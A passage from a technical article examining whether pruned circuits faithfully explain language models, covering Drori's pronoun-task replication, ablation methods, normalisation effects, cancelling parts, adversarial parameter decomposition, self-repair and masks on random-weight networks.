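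The researchers also analysed three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer computes two signals. The first is positive on any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts next.

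In this circuit, the query, the signal the head uses to search earlier text, appeared to be constant. To check, the researchers fixed it at one value in the full model and measured the loss on the whole range of training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token (a word or a piece of one), compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Treating the query as constant therefore works fairly well outside the task too, though not perfectly.

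The most informative check uses nested lists. After a flat list such as `[1, 2`, the model should write one closing bracket, and after a nested list it should write two. In the circuit, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head triggers the double bracket if the average is high enough, so the model doesn't really count. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

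| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | One |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One | Two |

An average gives the right answer on short, tidy lists but should fail in the last two rows, and both failures occurred. A stray bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list twice, and a long nested list made even the unpruned model close it only once. The second error varied with the strength of the channel that carries the average, which links it to this mechanism and not just to a general weakness on long inputs.

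The researchers used a circuit to choose shifted inputs on which they predicted the full model would give a particular wrong answer, and it did. A circuit that had only learned to do the task well would have predicted the correct answer. Dense models of similar ability also gave wrong answers on the long lists. Those models may compute an average too, but small models could fail on long lists for other reasons.

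The evidence covers one task, and its circuit was partly made by hand. Gao and colleagues removed some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate, but warned that rescaling can hide a node's other functions. Announcing the paper, Gao, posting as leogao (2025), described the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent", meaning that one circuit serves all the prompts in a task. This doesn't tell us how the circuit behaves on other kinds of prompts.

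According to the paper, the circuits also don't pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It requires, among other things, that every supposedly irrelevant node can be set to any value it has on ordinary text without harming the result. In early experiments, this was much harder to achieve than good performance under mean ablation.

### Drori's replication

Drori did his work in the Anthropic Fellows Program. He trained two-layer transformers on SimpleStories, a collection of short, simply written stories. One model was dense, and in the other three between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. All four had between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights. He then pruned them to three tasks:

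- completing "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she";
- completing "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her";
- ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The sparse models had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

He followed the published pruning method closely but replaced masked activations with zero instead of their mean, because this usually gave smaller circuits. The first task then needed about 10 nodes, compared with roughly 100 under mean ablation. He now thinks the larger circuits may have been more faithful. The second pronoun task is the experiment that tests new prompts. Some of his others compare activations before and after pruning, or use a task with nonsensical answers.

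### Match the first name or oppose the second

The second task is the example from the first section. The correct pronoun refers to the first name, but every prompt in the fitting set paired a male name with a female one, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name works equally well on those prompts.

| Prompt | Correct | Match the first | Oppose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
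| When Leo went to the shop, Mia urged … | him | him | him |
| When Rita was at the house, Alex hugged … | her | her | her |
| When Leo went to the shop, Alex urged … | him | him | her |
| When Rita was at the house, Mia hugged … | her | her | him |

The last two rows cover shifted inputs, which Drori ran on a model with 1 in 200 weights nonzero. His score is the average probability of the correct pronoun when "him" and "her" are the only options, though he also describes it as the share of prompts the model completes correctly. The full model scored 89 per cent on opposite-gender prompts and 81 per cent on same-gender ones, so it can't have been relying mainly on the second name.

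He then ran the search 100 times, changing the random starting mask and the order of the examples. In 77 runs the circuit reached a loss below 0.15, which means it gave the correct pronoun an average probability of at least 86 per cent on the prompts used to measure that loss. On same-gender prompts, the scores of these 77 circuits varied widely, with a large spike at zero. The circuits in the spike follow the second rule and confidently give the wrong pronoun. Drori shows the scores in a histogram but doesn't say how many circuits are in the spike, only that the search "often" found just this rule.

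The random seed determined how a circuit generalised, as it did for BERT's subnetworks on HANS, but here the circuits that generalised wrongly gave the opposite answers to the full model's. A researcher who examined one of them would have found a small, readable mechanism that does the task by a method the full model mostly doesn't use.

### Why more prompts of the same kind would not help

A little algebra shows what the fitting set leaves undetermined. Let g₁ be 1 if the first name is female and −1 if it is male, and define g₂ in the same way for the second name. Suppose the log-odds of "her", the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "him", are

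a·g₁ − b·g₂,

where a is the strength of the first rule and b the strength of the second. On opposite-gender prompts g₂ = −g₁, so the log-odds are (a + b)·g₁. On same-gender prompts g₂ = g₁, so they are (a − b)·g₁. The fitting set therefore constrains the sum of a and b but not their difference.

If every prompt had the average probability, the full model's 89 and 81 per cent would correspond to log-odds of 2.09 and 1.45, which would give a = 1.77 and b = 0.32.

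| | a | b | Opposite genders | Same gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model (rough estimate) | 1.77 | 0.32 | 89% | 81% |
| First rule only | 2.09 | 0 | 89% | 89% |
| Second rule only | 0 | 2.09 | 89% | 11% |
| Second rule only, stronger | 0 | 5 | 99% | 1% |

Held-out prompts of the same kind as those used for fitting would only repeat the third column. Five male and five female names make 50 ordered pairs of opposite gender, and the two rules agree on every pair, whatever the verb or place.

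Comparing the circuit with the full model instead of with the correct answers wouldn't solve this either. It would keep a + b near 2.09, but any split between a and b would still fit. The actual loss keeps falling as the sum rises, which is why the wrong circuits can give such high probabilities. An average probability of 89 per cent also means that the full model's own loss on these prompts is at least 0.117, so a circuit with a lower loss is doing the task better than the model it is meant to explain.

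Prompts that change only the first name's gender would distinguish between the rules. The paired prompts of Gao and colleagues also change only one cue, so a circuit can't succeed by using a second cue that changes along with it. But these pairs can't always distinguish between two ways of using the same cue. For example, counting brackets and averaging them give the same answer on short enough lists.

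### How far the result reaches

Drori criticizes the pruning and says that his results have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. His models are also tiny, with two layers compared with eight in most of the OpenAI experiments. He used zero ablation, whereas the original work used mean ablation. Nobody has shown that the published circuits for Python code have the same fault.

The 100 runs aren't fully independent, because Drori tuned the search settings once for each model and task, then used them in every run. An unlucky choice could have pushed many runs towards the wrong rule. He raises this concern because freezing the network's normalisation steps during pruning improved the same-gender scores in this model but worsened them in a smaller one. Repeating the tuning several times would show how much of the spike depends on the settings. Still, even one wrong circuit that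 passes the loss threshold shows that passing it doesn't guarantee the right rule.

### Checks that could work on the original prompts

Someone would know to use same-gender prompts to expose the fault only if they had already thought of the second rule. A better check would detect the fault using only the fitting set.

The necessity test from the OpenAI paper might show whether the circuit was what the full model relied on. In the rough estimate above, removing the second rule from the full model leaves a = 1.77 and lowers the score on opposite-gender prompts only from 89 to 85 per cent. Such a small loss would suggest that the full model relied on something else. In practice, though, the circuit's nodes may also serve the first rule, in which case removing them would do more damage and the test would be less clear.

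For a related measure, Drori ablated each node on its own, ranked the nodes by how much the task loss rose, and counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit he looked at scored poorly. But many of the top nodes missing from the circuits were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning, and he suspects that they only keep later activations in their usual range. If so, ablating them causes what Li and Janson call spoofing, and even a faithful circuit could score poorly.

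The reader who commented under the post about removals that cancel each other out also proposed a stronger test. The comment refers to "the first parameter decomposition paper" as the writer's own work, so it comes from one of the five researchers who wrote *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary pruning switches off all the unwanted nodes together, so the circuit it finds can depend on such cancelling. In the proposed test, an adversary (a second search) chooses which of the unwanted nodes to switch off to make the loss as high as possible. A faithful circuit should still work under every choice. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise in individual prompts and break faithful circuits as well.

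In the rough estimate, this test would detect the wrong circuit without any new prompts. The adversary could leave most of the network on and switch off only the first rule. The answer would then depend on b = 0.32, which gives the correct pronoun a probability of 58 per cent. If the second rule had been strong in the full model, the circuit would have passed the test, and it would have correctly described something the model does. The comment includes no results for this task, so the idea is untested here.

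Another commenter, who mentions "our experiments" and so probably worked on the OpenAI paper, was surprised that Drori used zero ablation, because mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits in those experiments. Drori had switched to zero ablation only to make his circuits smaller. If mean ablation had given smaller circuits in his models too, he would have had no reason to switch, and the 77 circuits might have been different.

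### Later work

The parameter decomposition researchers have since built an adversary into their own method. Their May 2026 post, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduces adversarial parameter decomposition, which splits the weights of a small language model into simple components. The interpretability company Goodfire explains in *Interpreting LM Parameters* that only a small fraction of these components should be needed to account for the network's behaviour on any one input. The method replaces nodes with its own components, so it doesn't repair a mask over nodes.

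In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined the sparse models of Gao and colleagues and of Drori without pruning them to a task. They tried to describe when each weight matters. They ablated one weight, collected the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for recognising such places. A rule might be "words that follow a verb of speaking".

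To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. Suppose ablating a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it at the places the rule picks out brings the loss down to 2.002, the rule recovers 80 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.009, the other places account for 10 per cent. A rule had to recover at least 75 per cent, leave at most 25 per cent to the other places, and apply to no more than half the text. They wrote and selected the rules on one slice of text, then tested them on others. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

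| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share a design and a source of training text. The sparse model's advantage is less than twofold on the text used to write the rules, but more than sixfold on the strictest test. Most of the dense models' apparent successes were coincidences in that first text. This supports sparse training, the part of the approach that Drori left open, though even in the best model 85 per cent of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. The new slices come from the same source as the first, so they are held-out inputs, not shifted ones. But they cover a model's general range of text rather than one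 sentence pattern, which makes a perfect coincidence like the opposite-gender names less likely. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

Drori also wanted someone to test attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on a single prompt, often using transcoders. He expected them to be more faithful than his circuits because their pruning doesn't directly minimise the task loss. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives some reason to doubt this. In a toy model whose true mechanism is known, a transcoder spanning several layers replaced a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced the same behaviour. This fault arises while the transcoder is being trained to imitate the model, before the graph is pruned.

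## How removing parts changes the activations that remain

Comparing outputs can show that a circuit no longer behaves like the full model, but not which parts changed. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori also compared the activations of individual parts in the full and pruned models. Several parts that the mask had kept played a different role in the pruned model.

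| Task | Part | Full model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He" or "she" | Layer 1, head 7 | The last word attends strongly to the name | The last word attends equally to every word |
| "Him" or "her" | Layer 0, node 1651 | Positive on male names | Negative on female names |
| "Him" or "her" | Layer 1, attention output 244 | At the last word, unrelated to the first name's gender | Positive if the first name is female, negative if it is male |
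| Question mark or full stop | Layer 1, MLP output 1455 | At the last word, unrelated to whether the sentence is a question | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere |

An attention head compares a query with a key for each earlier word and converts the resulting scores into shares of attention. The mask removed every query and key node, so all the scores were zero and every word got the same share. After "when leo ran to the beach," each word would get one seventh, counting the comma as a word.

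The circuit still works because the values it carries forward are strong on names and very weak on other words. If the value is −7 on "leo" and 0 elsewhere, equal attention delivers −1, which is enough to identify the gender. Drori says the full model could not have used this mechanism, presumably because its head also carries other values from other words. The difference could matter on new prompts. If a sentence contained both a man's name and a woman's, equal attention would mix the two signals, even if the full model's head selected one.

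The change in node 1651 may be less drastic than it looks. Suppose pruning changed its activation from 1 to 0 on male names and from 0 to −1 on female names. The activation is still higher by 1 on male names, so only the offset has changed. Removing a part that added 1 to the activation on every name would have this effect, and a later layer could still use the node to distinguish male from female names.

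The last two nodes, however, carry information after pruning that they didn't carry before. Let K be the sum of what a node receives from the kept parts of the full model, and R the sum of what it receives from the parts the mask removes. Its activation is K + R. After pruning, the kept parts send K′ instead, and a replacement value R₀ takes the place of R. The activation therefore changes by

(K′ − K) + (R₀ − R).

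For attention output 244, R₀ is zero, so the gender signal in the pruned model must come from K′. K may have contained the signal in the original model, with R cancelling it, or the kept parts may have started to carry it only after pruning changed their inputs. Drori's comparison doesn't distinguish these cases. A researcher could do so by giving the node its original K and leaving out R. If the gender signal appeared, R had been cancelling it.

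These are examples that Drori chose to show, and he doesn't report what share of the kept nodes change their role.

### Choosing a less disruptive replacement

The difference R₀ − R depends on the ablation method. With zero ablation, it is −R. With mean ablation, it averages to zero, so later parts receive inputs closer to their usual range. Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but he shows no side-by-side activations for such circuits, so it isn't known whether their nodes keep their roles better.

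Replacing an activation with its mean can still cause errors in a later layer that isn't linear. Suppose a component's activation v is 10 on three inputs and 18 on a fourth, and the next layer computes |v − 10|. The correct outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 8, but replacing v with its mean, 12, gives 2 on all four inputs.

| Replacement for v | Output | Total error over the four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 on every input | 32 |
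| Mean, 12 | 2 on every input | 12 |
| Value from a random input | 0 or 8 | 12 on average |
| 10 | 0 on every input | 8 |

Using 10 is what Li and Janson call optimal ablation. If M(x) is the full model's output and M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, the replacement is the constant that minimises

average over x of L(M(x; a), M(x)).

No other replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss is a weighted average of theirs and can't be lower than the lowest one. In the table, the error of 8 comes from losing the information in v. Zero ablation adds 24 to this and mean ablation adds 4, all of it from what Li and Janson call spoofing.

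Optimal ablation finds the constant by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. For the median component of GPT-2-small on the grammatical task, the loss under optimal ablation was 33 per cent of that under mean ablation and 18 per cent of that under resampling. Two thirds of that component's apparent importance under mean ablation was therefore due to the replacement value. Optimal ablation also ranked components in much the same order as a hand-designed method that takes the replacement from the same prompt with different names. Its rank correlation with that method was 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

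For a whole circuit, the best constants depend on which parts the mask keeps, so the search has to fit the constants and the mask together. Li and Janson report that this gives smaller circuits with lower loss. That result alone isn't evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, since Drori chose a different method, zero ablation, for a similar reason: it gave smaller circuits at the same loss. Fitting the constants also gives the search more ways to reduce the loss on the fitting set. However, Li and Janson do measure loss against the full model's predictions instead of the correct answers.

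Spoofing can make a component look important when its main function is to keep later activations at their usual size. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes such a case in a small language model completing "< u , v" with a closing bracket. The model gives the bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing all but one of the relevant parts of the last attention layer lowers this only to 0.498, but removing that one too nearly destroys the prediction. The researchers attribute this drop to the part's role in setting typical activation sizes. The part behaves like the seemingly meaningless nodes that ranked highly in Drori's single-node ablations.

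The damage from replacement values also differs between models. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Siyu Zhang replaced a random 10 per cent of an image transformer's nodes with their means. The dense model kept 76 per cent of its accuracy. Versions with 70 per cent of their weights removed kept about half, and versions with 90 per cent removed kept almost none. This can affect comparisons of circuit size, because a more fragile model may need to keep more nodes to avoid the damage. With 90 per cent of the weights removed, one model's circuits were 1.46 percentage points larger than the dense model's under mean ablation. Under resampling they were only 0.18 points larger, which could easily be due to chance.

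### How normalisation strengthens a weak signal

Transformers normalise the running sum before their layers read from it. In the simplest version, each entry xᵢ of a vector with n entries becomes

xᵢ / s, where s = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n).

The number s measures the vector's overall size. Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the entries first and usually includes learned constants, but only the division matters here.

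Suppose the component that favours the correct answer is 2 in a vector of size 10, so it is 0.2 after normalisation. A mask removes half of this component and most of the rest of the vector, leaving a component of 1 in a vector of size 2. After normalisation, the component is now 0.5. The next layer therefore receives it 2.5 times as strong as before, even though the mask halved it.

This can greatly reduce the number of nodes a circuit needs. For example, 20 nodes might each contribute 0.1 to the signal, with the log-odds of the correct answer equal to ten times the signal divided by the vector's size. Reaching Gao and colleagues' target loss of 0.15 takes log-odds of about 1.82, so the circuit needs four nodes if the vector has size 2 and 19 if it has size 10.

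Drori found that the running sum just before the final normalisation was smaller in the pruned model. To prevent the rescaling, he ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved every s, and used the saved values in the pruned model. The circuits became much larger at the same loss, as expected. However, they generalised better to same-gender prompts in one model and worse in another.

The effect of the last division helps explain the mixed result. It multiplies the log-odds of "her" over "him" by a positive number, which changes how confident an answer is but not which pronoun is more likely. Freezing s at that step therefore makes very small circuits less attractive but doesn't directly favour the rule that uses the first name. Freezing s at earlier steps can have other effects, because their outputs feed into non-linear layers. Drori was surprised by the result but still thinks freezing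 is right in principle.

Circuits in image transformers also depend on rescaling. When Zhang froze the scales of finished circuits that had learned from the correct labels, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points in the dense model, 19.2 in a model with 70 per cent of its weights removed, and 11.3 in one with 90 per cent removed. The models rely on rescaling to different degrees, so rescaling can distort comparisons of their circuit sizes.

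Freezing the scales during the search caused a new problem. Replacement activations sometimes made a vector much larger than it was in the full model, and dividing by the old, smaller s produced numbers too large for the computer to handle. Nine circuits ended up with no nodes at all. Zhang instead divided by

max(s_full, s_pruned).

If s is 10 in the full model and 2 in the pruned one, dividing by the larger value, 10, prevents the amplification. If s rises to 40 in the pruned model, dividing by 40 prevents the overflow. The resulting circuit can't run on its own because every normalisation step uses the full model's value of s.

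This rule changed the direction of Zhang's comparison. With the rule, across 20 image categories, circuits in the model with 70 per cent of its weights removed were larger than the dense model's by 0.77 percentage points of all nodes, and those in the model with 90 per cent removed were larger by 0.29 points. Without it, they were smaller by 0.18 and 2.32 points, respectively. Only the 0.77-point difference is clearly different from zero, but a researcher who looked at the averages without the rule would have concluded that removing weights simplifies the circuits.

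Counting connections gives that impression even with the rule. The circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, but removing 70 or 90 per cent of the weights evenly across the network would shrink a circuit by a factor of 3.3 or 10 anyway. As a share of the surviving weights, the circuits grew slightly, from 22.8 per cent to 24.2 and 24.9 per cent in two of the models.

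### Removed parts that cancel each other

Cancellation can occur without normalisation. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer that has none. One feature, a unit in a transcoder fitted to the model, is active at line breaks in code. Text position affects this feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions add up to a roughly constant amount. The direct connections alone suggest that the feature depends on where the line break occurs, because the strongest positive ones come from positions in the text.

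For example, the direct contributions at three positions might be 3, 2 and 1, and the contributions through attention might be 0, 1 and 2, so the sum is always 3. A mask that drops only the attention path makes the feature depend on position. A mask that replaces both paths with their averages changes nothing, although each path on its own has a large effect.

The same paper tests a pruning method that should be less vulnerable to this problem. The method estimates how much removing each connection on its own would change the model's predictions, averaged over about 537 million tokens, and prunes the connections with the smallest effects. A strong connection in a cancelling pair should have a large estimated effect and be kept. Pruning 70 per cent of the connections raised the loss by only 0.01, equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct token by about 1 per cent. Pruning 85 per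 cent raised the loss by 0.1, equivalent to lowering that probability by about 10 per cent.

The drawback is that the remaining subnetwork is large. The researchers had expanded a model of 2.9 million weights into one with about 331 million so that every pair of units had its own connection. Keeping 30 per cent of these leaves roughly 100 million, far too many for a person to read. Learning a mask can produce a much smaller subnetwork, partly because parts whose effects cancel out can be removed together.

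Optimal ablation doesn't prevent this problem, because it uses the replacement constants that do the least damage. If two removed signals cancel, their replacements can cancel too. Detecting the problem requires replacements that don't cancel.

### Switching parts off by different amounts

The unit from the first section, ReLU(a + b − c), outputs 5 when a = 5 and b = c = 4, and it still outputs 5 when b and c are removed. But if b stays at 75 per cent of its strength and c at 25 per cent, the output is 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. If b and c didn't matter, the output would stay at 5 whatever their strengths. With independent random strengths, the output differs from 5 by about 1.3 on average. The largest possible difference is 4, when one signal is fully on and the other fully off.

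Parameter decomposition methods build this kind of test into training. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use random strengths. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. Goodfire explains that a trained function then estimates how important each subcomponent is, and that this determines how far the method may switch it off. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds an adversary. Its training procedure works as follows:

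1. For every token, a second network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1.
2. Each subcomponent gets a strength m between g and 1. If g = 1 it must stay fully on, and if g = 0 it can have any strength.
3. The method compares the resulting prediction with the full model's, using KL divergence.
4. It does this both for random strengths and for strengths that gradient ascent has chosen to make the divergence as large as possible.
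5. Training reduces both divergences while also pushing the importance values down.

An ordinary learned mask only has to work when every discarded part is completely off. Here, g sets a minimum strength, and the model should keep working for every combination of strengths above that minimum.

Testing only with random strengths can miss many small cancellations. Suppose 100 pairs of discarded signals cancel, and each signal has a size of 0.1. With random strengths, the errors partly average out and typically add up to about 0.4. An adversary can switch off one signal in every pair, choosing which one so that all the errors add up, which produces an error of 10.

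The researchers saw this difference on the sentence "The princess lost her crown." Their target was a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, which their method had decomposed into about 10,000 active subcomponents. After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They froze the subcomponents and learned new importance values for this one prediction, with and without the adversary:

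| Ablation used in the search | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with the rest off | Probability with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely off | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial strengths | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

A search with random strengths alone kept 14 subcomponents, and it also fell below 0.0005 against the adversary.

The six-part circuit is easy to read. One path carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and another uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. These paths closely match the two strongest ones in the larger circuit, so the small circuit reflects mechanisms in the larger one. It also works on "The lady lost her crown", where it gives "her" a probability of 0.895 with everything else off. But it leaves out the parts that suppress competing predictions. Because those competing predictions are also switched off,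 the circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does.

A circuit that omits most of the computation would therefore have passed a test on a similar sentence. The larger circuit is not fully faithful either. With the rest of the model turned off, it gives "her" a probability of 1.000, because the search rewarded that answer rather than a match to the full model's 0.586. Its score also still drops to 0.443 against the adversary.

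### Limits on the adversary

The comment under Drori's post recommended making the adversary use the same choice of which discarded parts to leave on for a whole batch of prompts. Suppose 100 discarded parts each add 0.1 to the log-odds of the correct answer on some prompts and subtract 0.1 on others, at random. If the adversary can choose separately for each prompt, it can leave on only the roughly 50 parts that lower the log-odds on that prompt, for a total drop of about 5.

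If the adversary has to make one choice for a batch of 1,000 prompts, most of this advantage disappears, because each part helps on about as many prompts as it hurts. The best choice would lower the log-odds by only about 0.13 on average. A real cancellation usually pushes the answer in the same harmful direction on many prompts, so the adversary can still expose it. The researchers require one choice per batch when they evaluate their decomposition.

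The adversary also searches for only a limited number of steps, which in the princess test was four steps of gradient ascent. For the decomposition as a whole, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. Passing such a test therefore means little unless the number of steps is also reported.

There is a practical reason to want at least some robustness. Suppose S₁ is the set of parts that explains the model's output on input x₁, and S₂ the set that explains its output on x₂. A researcher who wants one explanation for both needs

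f(x₁; S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁; S₁),

and the same for x₂. The parts in S₂ must not disturb the answer on x₁ when they are switched back on. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* illustrates how badly this could fail with a decomposition that has a separate component for every training example, each built to give the right output on that example alone. Every explanation would contain one part and match perfectly, but the collection would be a lookup table unrelated to the model's computation.

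The researchers don't know exactly how much robustness is enough. In one toy case, complete robustness would rule out an explanation that they consider valid. They suggest identifying which combinations of parts someone will realistically want to switch off, and requiring the explanation to hold when those are off. This seems sensible for editing a model, where the planned changes are known, but it is harder to apply when the aim is to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

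In their post announcing the work, they say the results cast doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods. The worry is reasonable, but they demonstrated the problem on only a few prompts in one small model, using subcomponents from their own decomposition. They did not, for example, run the adversary on the masks over BERT's attention heads. With only 144 heads, there are far fewer possible sets of removals whose effects cancel than with thousands of nodes.

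### Later parts that take over

Removing one part sometimes causes a later part to change its activation and make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. Suppose an early part sends a signal e = 5 straight to the output, and a later part adds ReLU(5 − e), which is 0. If removing the early part sets e to 0, the later part adds 5 and the output is still 5.

| Parts left on | Early signal | Later part | Output |
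|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the later part | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the early part | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an early part of a model produces the output on some input, and a later part is inactive on that input but takes over if the early part is removed. Ablating the early part alone leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that the early part is unimportant. A mask could then keep only the later part, and the resulting circuit would give the right output through a mechanism the full model wasn't using.

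This differs from cancellation, where both signals are already present before the removal. It is also harder for an adversary to detect. If e is at half strength, each part contributes 2.5. The total is 5 at any strength, so a mask that keeps only the later part passes, as does one that keeps only the early part. Comparing activations would reveal the change here, because the later part goes from 0 in the full model to 5 in the circuit.

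Removing parts in pairs can also reveal self-repair. In the table, removing either part alone causes no loss, but removing both causes a loss of 5. A joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses therefore suggests self-repair but doesn't prove it, since one part may depend on another. BERT's three early heads showed such an excess on sentence pairs with swapped subject and object.

In the bracket example from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the two subcomponents that contribute most to the closing bracket are in layers 2 and 3, and neither seems to compensate for the loss of the other on this prompt. Removing the one in layer 2 lowers the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.243, removing the one in layer 3 lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In log-odds, the separate losses are 1.33 and 1.86, which add up to 3.19, close to the joint loss of 3.22.

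On the same prompt, the effect of an ablation also depends on which other parts are active. Removing the circuit's attention outputs in layer 1 from the full model lowers the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the circuit with everything else switched off leaves the probability at about 1. When an adversary sets the strengths of the discarded parts instead, the same removal lowers it to 0.021. An ablation inside the isolated circuit would therefore suggest that the layer does nothing, even though it is essential when competing parts are active.

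## What masks can find in a network that never learned the task

The masks described so far came from trained networks, and most isolated something the full model could already do. But a mask can also make a network perform a task it never learned, even when all its weights are random. Finding a subnetwork that does a task well is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the full model has a mechanism for that task.

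### Masks on random weights

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) studied small image classifiers, including one with 266,000 weights that sorted handwritten digits from the MNIST collection into ten classes. With random weights, it scored about 10 per cent, the same as guessing, and removing weights at random didn't help. They then trained the network, noted which weights ended up large without changing sign, and kept only those weights in the untrained version, at their random starting values. This raised accuracy to about 80 per cent.

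Zhou and colleagues had first made a mask using information from a training run. They next learned a mask without training the weights. They gave each weight an adjustable probability of being kept and lowered the loss by changing only these probabilities. The network got 95.3 per cent of the test digits right, compared with 97.7 per cent when they trained the weights instead. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a larger network reached 65.4 per cent with a learned mask and 75.4 per cent with trained weights. They conclude that masking is itself a way of training a network.

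Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. Their method, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and runs the network with the highest-scoring share of weights in each layer. The scores of removed weights keep changing, so a weight can return if its contribution would lower the loss. They applied the method to a Wide ResNet-50 in which every weight in a layer had the same size and a random sign. A subnetwork with 30 per cent of the weights reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, matching a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size. A fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1 per cent.

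Ramanujan and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest when the mask kept between 30 and 70 per cent of the weights. They point out that the number of possible masks is largest at 50 per cent. Accuracy also rose when they widened the network but kept the same number of weights in the mask. Both results suggest that accuracy depends on how many masks the search can choose from.

Masking can also make a language model with random weights useful. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a translation model from one layer of random weights by applying a different mask to those weights for each layer of the model. With trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), it achieved 98 and 92 per cent of the scores of trained transformers on two benchmarks. Without trained embeddings, its scores fell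 from 34.1 to 29.5 on one benchmark and from 25.2 to 17.3 on the other.

The most recent of these experiments is by Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*. Edge-popup needs a researcher to choose the share of weights to keep in each layer. Double-scoring adds dummy scores that compete with the real ones for places in the mask, so the search settles each layer's share itself. Christopherson and colleagues fitted masks to 5,000 images of clothing from the FashionMNIST collection and tested them on its full test set:

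| Mask on random weights | Fraction kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 8.9% |
| SNIP | 10% | 9.5% |
| Edge-popup | 10% | 77.7% |
| Double-scoring | 10% | 78.0% |
| Double-scoring | 18.7% | 82.7% |

At equal size, edge-popup and double-scoring do about equally well, so double-scoring's main benefit is that it needs less tuning. Training the surviving weights afterwards improved the larger double-scoring subnetwork by only about one percentage point, so nearly all the learning had already happened while the mask was being trained. SNIP, which needs no training run, stayed at chance, so in this experiment only a learned mask produced the ability.

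These subnetworks work on images that the search did not use, so they would pass a held-out test of task performance. They would fail any comparison with the full model, which is only guessing. This comparison is much less informative when the full model is good at the task, because the full model and a mechanism created by the search would both give mostly correct answers.

### Why a random network contains so many smaller ones

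Suppose a small target network has a weight of 0.30, and the corresponding part of a random network has the weights 0.82, −0.63, 0.47, −0.35 and 0.12. The closest single weight, 0.47, is off by 0.17. But a mask can keep several weights whose effects add up, and 0.82 − 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.31, which is off by only 0.01. A set of n weights has 2^n subsets, so the smallest achievable error shrinks very quickly as n grows.

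*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) gave the first proof that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork approximating any given smaller one. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, used sums like the one above to show that the random network can be much smaller than the first proof required. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The target is a ReLU network in which no layer's weights can make a vector longer.
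- The random network has twice as many layers. It is also wider, by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the target's size and of the precision required.
- Its weights are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, though some other distributions also work.
- The inputs are vectors of length at most 1.

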